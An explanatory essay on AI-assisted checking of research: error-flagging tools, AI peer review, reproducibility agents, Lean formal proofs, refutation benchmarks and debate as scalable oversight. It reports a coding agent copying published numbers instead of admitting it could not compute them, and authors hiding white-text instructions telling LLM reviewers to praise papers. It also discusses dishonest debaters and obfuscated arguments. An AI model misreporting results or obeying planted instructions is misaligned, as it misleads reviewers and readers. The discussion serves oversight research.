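Published papers contain a lot of mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and a machine-learning journal, and it flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. It flagged none in only 19 papers. The checker uses one LLM to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent tables, and a second to remove false flags. It costs less than $0.50 per paper.

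The researchers themselves then reviewed all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They had picked papers with at least one flag that looked serious, so precision might differ with other reviewers or papers. If it is about the same, each real mistake costs less than 13 cents to find, not counting the cost of human review.

Mistakes in general, unlike invented citations, are so common that even an imperfect checker is usually right when it reports one. For the same reason, finding a mistake in a paper is weak evidence that the paper is bad. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, which hardly matters. In another, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. The reviewers considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes, about a third, substantive, and the checker had labelled 62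 of those as substantive.

Many false flags came from misreading. In one case, the software that converts PDFs to text lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues also found that flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags on unaltered astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

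Checking all 73,900 submissions expected at the three conferences in 2026 would cost about $37,000, at $0.50 each. With 4.7 flags per paper and ten minutes to review each flag, people would then need only 47 minutes per paper, or nearly 58,000 hours in total. Each paper's authors can do this review, as with flagged citations.

Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted to ICML and STOC, a conference on the theory of computing. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. Of these, 35% at ICML and 12% at STOC said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Only 65% at ICML and 56% at STOC said its comments were mostly or entirely factual, but over 90% in both groups said they would use it again. Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer.

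Paper mills can use the same checkers. A mill that pays $0.50 to remove the inconsistencies from a fabricated study will have a more convincing paper to sell, and the journal's checker will flag fewer problems in it.

### AI in peer review

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, ran the first conference-wide trial of AI reviews. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

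Authors and reviewers who answered a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in finding technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused too much on minor issues.

However, only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The AI reviews were cheap and mostly welcome, but there is little sign that they changed many decisions. That may be partly by design, because the system did not give scores or recommend whether to accept a paper.

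Some reviewers use AI without saying so. Jayaram and colleagues cite a finding by Pangram, a company that makes AI-detection software, that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules. Reviews written with similar models may also miss the same errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the nine together were worth about two independent votes.

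Pooling systems is more useful when one correct catch is enough. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system found 71. But someone who pools several systems has to read all their comments, and GPT-5.5 alone made 512 on ten papers. Litvak did not measure how many of those were wrong.

AI reviewers also give authors a new way to cheat. Some have added hidden instructions to their manuscripts, for example in white text on a white background, telling any LLM that reads the file to praise the paper. Conferences can search for hidden text, but authors can also cheat without it by testing many versions of a paper on an LLM the conference is likely to use and keeping the wording that gets the best review.

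### Errors in the data and code

A paper's text can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a survey records a missing age as 99 and the researchers forget to remove those entries. The tables might all agree because they all contain the same mistake. Someone has to open the data or rerun the code to find it.

Sometimes the shared files don't run. *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (Lakens, 2026) describes a tool that looks for common causes, such as missing files and file paths that work only on the author's computer. The tool's reproducibility check doesn't need AI.

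Coding agents can often repair such problems. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked for specific results. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and reproduced every requested result for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the results right and reproduced every requested result for 35.8% of the papers. People had already confirmed that the materials gave the published results, except in ten deliberately impossible tasks, so these figures measure the agents' ability and not how reproducible social science is.

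Both agents recognised all the impossible tasks, which lacked the necessary data or code. But when the researchers supplied the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that it could not calculate one. A checker that can see the expected answer may repeat it, as GPT-4o could have done when it could see PolitiFact's verdict.

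Success rates are much lower on papers that nobody has selected for working code. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that a company used agents to audit the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34, and more than 80% in only eight. Some failures were due to missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that are no longer available. Other failures were real discrepancies. For example, one paper claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the published version had trained 6.31%.

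The largest audit, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 economics articles, or 78%. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, people reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 articles. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of articles and the second is a share of claims. If an article has ten claims and each has an independent 85% chance of being reproducible, there is an 80% chance that at least one is not.

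AI makes it possible to run some checks on far more papers than before. Earlier researchers had checked how much the results of nine articles depend on a few data points. Schwartz and colleagues ran this check on 1,908 articles. In 963 of them, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%.

These checks cost more than reading the text. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested whether the results of ten papers held up under other reasonable methods of analysis. The median time was 3.2 hours per paper and the median cost was $56, over 100 times the cost of Bianchi and colleagues' check but less than a journalist earns in two hours.

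Finding errors may still require some human work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* describes an experiment in which 288 researchers, in 103 teams, tried to reproduce published results and find coding errors. Teams that worked with ChatGPT did no better than teams that worked without it, and teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worse. ChatGPT was a chatbot at the time, not a coding agent, so newer tools might well give different results.

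The main obstacle is often that authors share too little of their data and code. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 psychology articles that human teams tried to reproduce. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% when they started from the final dataset but only 28.4% when they started from the raw data, often because they couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned it. An agent that receives only the final dataset can't find mistakes made in producing it. When authors share no code, agents have to rebuild the analysis from the paper's description, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that they still struggle to do this reliably for whole tables and papers.

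### Repeating the experiment

A study with correct text, sound data and working code can still report an effect that isn't there, because of chance or a flaw in the experiment. Large replication projects have reproduced only 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. Researchers usually have to collect new data to find out which results are real.

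Replicating studies takes a lot of work. SCORE, a project that began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers, analysed 3,900 social science papers but replicated only 164 (New York Times, 2026). An LLM can help plan a replication or analyse its results, but somebody still has to recruit the volunteers and run the sessions.

AI can do more when the experiment runs on a computer. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent repeated calculations from 111 papers in computational physics. Its results were within 5% of the published figure for 75.8% of 571 values, and within 10% for 83.2%. Sometimes new data also become available without anyone running an experiment. Schwartz and colleagues mention an LLM system that reconstructed the main results of 1,328 finance papers and tested 1,005 of them on market data from after the original studies.

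SCORE grew out of a hope that AI could predict which studies to trust. Even rough predictions would help researchers decide which studies to repeat first. But a model trained on the text of papers could overrate well-written ones, as some reviewers did, and fabricators could learn to write whatever it rates highly.

Fabricated data are the hardest to detect. Someone who invents an experiment can have an LLM generate answers from 200 imaginary volunteers and write code that computes the paper's results from those answers. The means will pass GRIM, the p-values will pass statcheck, and an agent will reproduce every table. A suspicious editor could ask for consent forms, payment records or the original files from the survey software, but a reader who has only the paper, data and code may have no way to tell that the volunteers never existed.

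## When can a claim carry a proof that is cheap to check?

A reader who has a paper, its data and its code may still not know whether the study's volunteers existed. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof can include everything the conclusion depends on. If the author writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and readers don't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

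The language most mathematicians use for this is Lean, as Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Here is a complete Lean theorem about 8,633, the number factored earlier:

```
theorem factors : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨89, 97, by decide⟩
```

The first line is the statement that there are whole numbers a and b, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,633. The second line is the proof, which supplies 89 and 97 and has Lean do the arithmetic. If someone puts in 83 and 103 instead, Lean rejects the proof.

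Longer proofs work the same way. Each step has to follow from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked, and authors can draw on Mathlib, a large library of such theorems. A small program called the kernel does the final check. An AI system can write the proof even if it often hallucinates, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains an invalid step.

The kernel can have bugs, and Lean's has had at least one that affected its ability to reject invalid proofs. Anyone relying on a Lean proof should also check that it adds no assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that lets an author skip a step.

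### Proofs without referees

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

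OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a very short time. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and finished the Lean version the next day. The same release included a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about how hard computing problems are.

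In each case, the Lean check established that the formal theorem is true before any referee had read the proof. Human checking can take much longer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, fixed some problems, and ended up with more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed the result in November 2026.

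Until recently, writing a formal proof took so much skilled work that few people tried. AI has changed this quickly. In May 2026 Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The mathematician Scott Armstrong reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026) that formalising a 145-page paper of his took about 36 hours.

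The cost of finding proofs has also fallen. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of solving ten open problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That would pay for about seven hours of a reporter's time, and few mathematicians could referee a proof of an open problem that quickly. Without formal proofs, checking a solution would therefore usually cost more than finding it, as in fact-checking. Formal proofs avoid this problem because the author's computer does most of the verification before publication, and each reader only has to rerun the check.

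Rerunning a proof check isn't always easy. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at its 13-million-line Fermat proof. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he describes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena.

Papers without formal proofs still need referees. On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42% of the problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to Buzzard, the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error, and none had been checked in Lean.

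### Is it the right theorem?

Lean shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It can't show that the formal statement means what its author intended.

A misstatement that makes the theorem false is fairly harmless. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that is false because it doesn't exclude zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but the kernel will reject any attempted proof, so the mistake is likely to be noticed.

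Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because they can be proved. If the theorem about 8,633 didn't require a and b to be larger than 1, Lean would accept 1 × 8,633 as an answer. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show whether 8,633 is prime.

A reader can spot the missing condition in a one-line statement in a few seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In November the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Reading them at 100 lines an hour would take about 56 hours. That is far less work than reading the original proof, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

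Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition of one group would usually leave the real group off the list and make the theorem false. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition were so loose that it covered every group.

The best example of the problem is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, and showing that it is mathematically well defined is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The informal proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who concentrated on checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof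 matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

According to the November report *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This required experts who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and they finished about a month after OpenAI announced the result.

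Sometimes nobody has tried to state the main result formally. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

AI can help formalise claims, but someone still has to decide what each formal statement should mean. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that formalises a paper and stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one reading. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), a test of AI systems, mathematicians wrote and audited all 341 formal statements and left only the proofs to the AI. The systems' success depended mainly on whether they could build definitions and intermediate results that Mathlib lacked. Once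 people have checked a definition, everyone can reuse it, so formalising claims should take less work as the libraries grow.

### What the written proof adds

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

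Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The difference matters mostly to mathematicians who want to reuse that estimate, since the Lean proof doesn't guarantee the paper's version.

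Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why something is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complained that the paper presenting an AI proof in his field buried its key idea in Section 4, and that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data that experts still have to turn into understanding.

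Lean also can't check whether a proof gives proper credit. The Yang–Mills committee concluded that OpenAI's submission had not properly credited the earlier work it built on. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. To settle a dispute like this, someone would need records such as emails, server logs and training records, as with most other claims about what people did.

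### Breaking a wrong program

A false general claim can have a certificate too. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write a general claim as

H(x) ⟹ P(x) for every x

where H is a condition and P is what the claim says about anything that meets it. A counterexample is an x for which H is true and P is false. In Elliot Temple's example, H(x) is "x is a raven", P(x) is "x is black", and the counterexample is a white raven.

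According to Leech and colleagues, 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Not all counterexamples are easy to check. One of the results, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), is that Borsuk's conjecture fails in dimension nine. The conjecture implies that any bounded shape in nine-dimensional space can be cut into ten pieces, each of smaller diameter than the whole. Anyone who offers a shape as a counterexample also has to prove that it can't be cut this way.

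Programs are easier, because running one on a single input can show that it is wrong. Sinha and colleagues built REFUTE, a collection of 324 wrong programs from the programming contest site Codeforces. A model received the problem and the wrong program, and had to produce a valid input on which the program gave a wrong answer. Software then compared the program's output with that of a correct one. For each model, the table shows how many of the wrong programs it found such an input for, using its best method, and the share of the problems it should be able to solve, estimated from its contest rating.

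| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Wrong programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% |

Even with a correct program for comparison, o3-mini found counterexamples for only 9.3% of the wrong programs. This counts against Temple's view that criticism is easier than proof. Although a counterexample is easy to check here, finding one was harder for these models than writing a correct program.

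The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Sinha and colleagues deliberately chose programs that were hard to break. They dropped any that a minute of random testing could break, and gave priority to programs that had passed every official test before another contestant broke them. They removed the easiest problems, but didn't select the rest for being equally hard to solve. The models would surely have broken many more programs in an ordinary sample of wrong ones.

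The models are also nearly two years old. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes an agent built to generate inputs that break wrong programs, though it misses some subtle flaws. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents could catch errors that official tests missed, and came close to matching what those tests caught, when given a problem and one correct solution. OpenAI's 78 mathematical counterexamples also suggest that AI has become much better at refutation, but none of these results comes from the same test as REFUTE.

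### What a passed test covers

A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but a passed test shows only that the program works on that input. The wrong programs in REFUTE had passed a median of 17 tests before failing one. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 98% chance of passing 17 random tests, and a 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 3,000 tests. Testing every input is usually infeasible. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

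Random testing is even less likely to catch a fault that someone hid on purpose. While building REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues removed 21 programs whose authors had apparently inserted code that gave a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appeared in the input. Random tests would almost never include that number, but a person reading the code could easily see the trick, so checking software often requires reading it as well as running it.

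A formal proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, the formal description of what the program should do. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, which rules out trivial answers just as requiring a and b to be larger than 1 does.

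Certificates are especially useful when someone can keep trying until a claim passes the check. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) generated many small programs for each of 60 tasks and compared two checkers for picking the best one. One checker ran the programs on the task's eight examples, and the other was a simple statistical model that judged them by their surface features. When choosing from 2,048 programs, the first checker picked programs that got 83% of the examples right on average. The second checker's picks got only 10% right, which was worse than when it had only 512 programs to choose from. With more candidates, it became more likely that one would look good without being good. A fabricator can search in the same way, by rewriting an article until a fact-checking system approves it.

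### Claims about the world

Very few everyday claims can carry a certificate this strong. Reddy M and Karmakar think that checkers that are sound, hard to game and take little effort to run exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. They consider formalising empirical claims, such as "this drug target is promising", an unsolved problem.

Part of an empirical claim can often be formalised. Morgan Griffith's claim that US greenhouse emissions had fallen could be written as an inequality between the totals for 2007 and 2017, and Lean could instantly confirm that 6,472 is less than 7,371, which nobody disputes. But the proof would assume both totals, and their accuracy depends on how emissions were measured. Whether 2007 is a fair starting point depends on what Griffith meant by "previous years".

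Writing claims formally could still help by forcing people to say what they mean. To write "Iceland had a baby boom" as a formula, someone would have to define a boom before anyone looked at the birth records. But few people who post jokes or rumours would make the effort.

Reddy M and Karmakar propose checking claims about the future against what happens. An AI system would write its reasoning as a ledger of specific claims, each with a probability, and gain or lose points once the outcome is known. The points would follow a "proper" scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. One such rule gives a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

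Checking a claim against its outcome would work reasonably well for a forecast of next year's inflation, because a statistics office will publish the figure. Reddy M and Karmakar seem too optimistic in arguing that reality can't be gamed, only predicted, when a claim depends on someone's report of what happened, because that person can be mistaken or dishonest. So far Reddy M and Karmakar have tested the idea only on small programs and coding problems, where running the code gives the outcome at once. Many of the claims people argue about, such as a rumour about why a minister resigned, would never be settled.

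## Can a weaker judge check a stronger AI?

When a claim can't come with a certificate, someone has to weigh the evidence, and they may know much less about the subject than the AI system that made the claim. Another AI system can help, but then the judge has to decide whether to believe it. Research on scalable oversight studies methods that let people or weaker AI systems judge work they could not have produced or fully checked alone. Most of this research is meant to help train AI systems safely, but it is also relevant to fact-checking, because the experiments measure how much AI help improves a judge's verdicts and when it makes them worse.

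In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) got an encouraging result from the simplest method, letting people chat with an unreliable LLM while they worked on difficult tasks. People with the chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than people without it. The chatbot made mistakes but had no particular incentive to mislead anyone. Debate is meant for cases where an AI system does gain by convincing the judge, whether or not it is right.

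### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with simple rules:

1. Two AI debaters see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

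Once the systems have trained on enough debates, users can skip the debate and ask for an answer. The method depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

That can be true alongside Brandolini's law, although it sounds like the opposite, because the two describe different situations. Brandolini's fabricator makes a claim and moves on, whereas a debater has to defend the claim against an equally capable opponent, and every defence gives the opponent something new to attack. The rules also prevent a Gish gallop, because a debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses.

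A small example, based on one from Irving and colleagues, shows how this can save the judge work. Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all. Alice therefore has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this on the chosen half until one number is left.

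| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules for Bob. The judge didn't have to trust Bob, because if he had disputed a correct count, the debate could have ended at a number Alice was right about. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

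The same thing can happen with less tidy questions. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI system writing a large change to a program and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

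Irving and colleagues compare the power of debate with that of other methods using complexity theory. They replace the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. H returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a single adviser can show the judge some evidence x about a question q, the answer is yes when

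∃x such that H(q, x) = 1

Problems of this kind form the class NP. Factoring is an example, since the adviser can show the judge 89 and 97. In a debate, Alice and Bob alternate, and the answer is yes when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement and answer whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge rules for her. With perfect play, this kind of debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as problems with no known short piece of evidence that would convince a judge, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

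The result requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also ran one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### When neither side can find the flaw

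An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, quick tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Bob has run one on a 600-digit number, and Alice insists that the number is prime. She splits her case into two claims: that the number has no factor between 1 and some number X, and that it has none from X up to the number itself. At least one claim must be false, but Bob can't say which without finding a factor, and that may take more computing power than he has.

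In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and other researchers had people debate physics questions, and found that the dishonest side could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. This was the first time that what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem appeared in practice. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The judge also can't reject a long argument just because the opponent insists it has a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

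The original theory avoided the problem by assuming that the honest debater could use exponential computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates that an honest side with only polynomial computing can win, even if the dishonest side has exponentially more. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the program, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

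In the 2025 proposal, prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob (the estimator) now gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If her argument contains an error that neither of them can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Bob therefore wins without finding the error, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's.

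The drawback is that some sound arguments will also lose. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. The conclusion is about 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely, but only about 37% likely if each is 99% likely. Few people can tell 99% from 99.9%, so Bob can defeat the argument by being slightly pessimistic about every step. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities change a little. For a fact-checker, this means wrongly flagging more true claims in order to miss fewer lies.

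An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

### Debates with human judges

The best early results came from questions about long science-fiction stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of an LLM read a story and argued for different answers. The judge couldn't see the story, but software marked any quotation that really came from it. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge can question a single LLM that argues for a wrong answer half the time.

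| Help the judge had | Human judges correct | LLM judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Human judges who read a debate were right about as often as people who could read the story, who were right at least 89% of the time in earlier research. A typical story would take more than 20 minutes to read, while the debates were at most 900 words, or about four minutes of reading.

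More persuasive debaters led LLM judges to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants, who argue unopposed, led them to less accurate ones. Persuasion seems much less dangerous when the judge also hears an equally persuasive opponent.

These judges mostly lacked information, and the debaters could supply it in verified quotations, which work like small certificates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to fact-checking. Its 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptics. GPT-4o used reference sources to argue both sides in debates and one side in consultancy.

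Debate raised the share of correct verdicts from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups gained about seven percentage points from debate. The consultant did the most damage when it argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of whom still gave the right answer afterwards.

Each session took about 11 minutes, which would cost $5.31 at a reporter's wage. With an accuracy gain of 6.9 points, one more correct verdict takes 14 to 15 debates and costs about $77. That is less than the $116 in wages for a four-hour professional check, but three in ten verdicts are still wrong after a debate.

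The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested judges who knew very little about the subject. It used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

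Of 92 judges, 38 (41.3%) answered correctly before a debate and 53 (57.6%) did afterward. Accuracy did not improve after consultancy. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining verdicts seems to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. An editor could accept those confident verdicts, but that would leave nearly three quarters of the total for an expert to check.

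These experiments suggest that debate helps people most when it brings out evidence they can confirm. Khan and colleagues gave judges verified quotations, and Rahman and colleagues gave them cited sources. Carro and colleagues' judges apparently had to rely much more on the arguments themselves, and they did worst. But the questions and judges also differed across the experiments, so access to evidence may not explain the whole difference in results.

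### When the judge is an AI

Human judges cost far more than the AI systems they listen to, so a cheap check would need an AI judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but the researchers point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

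In another, more realistic test, the stronger model chose which answer to defend. Judges who heard only from this model, acting as a consultant, were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When there was also an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

Debate has had mixed results with newer judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model.

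*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its tests, a strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 changed when it read the critic's response as well as the proposer's.

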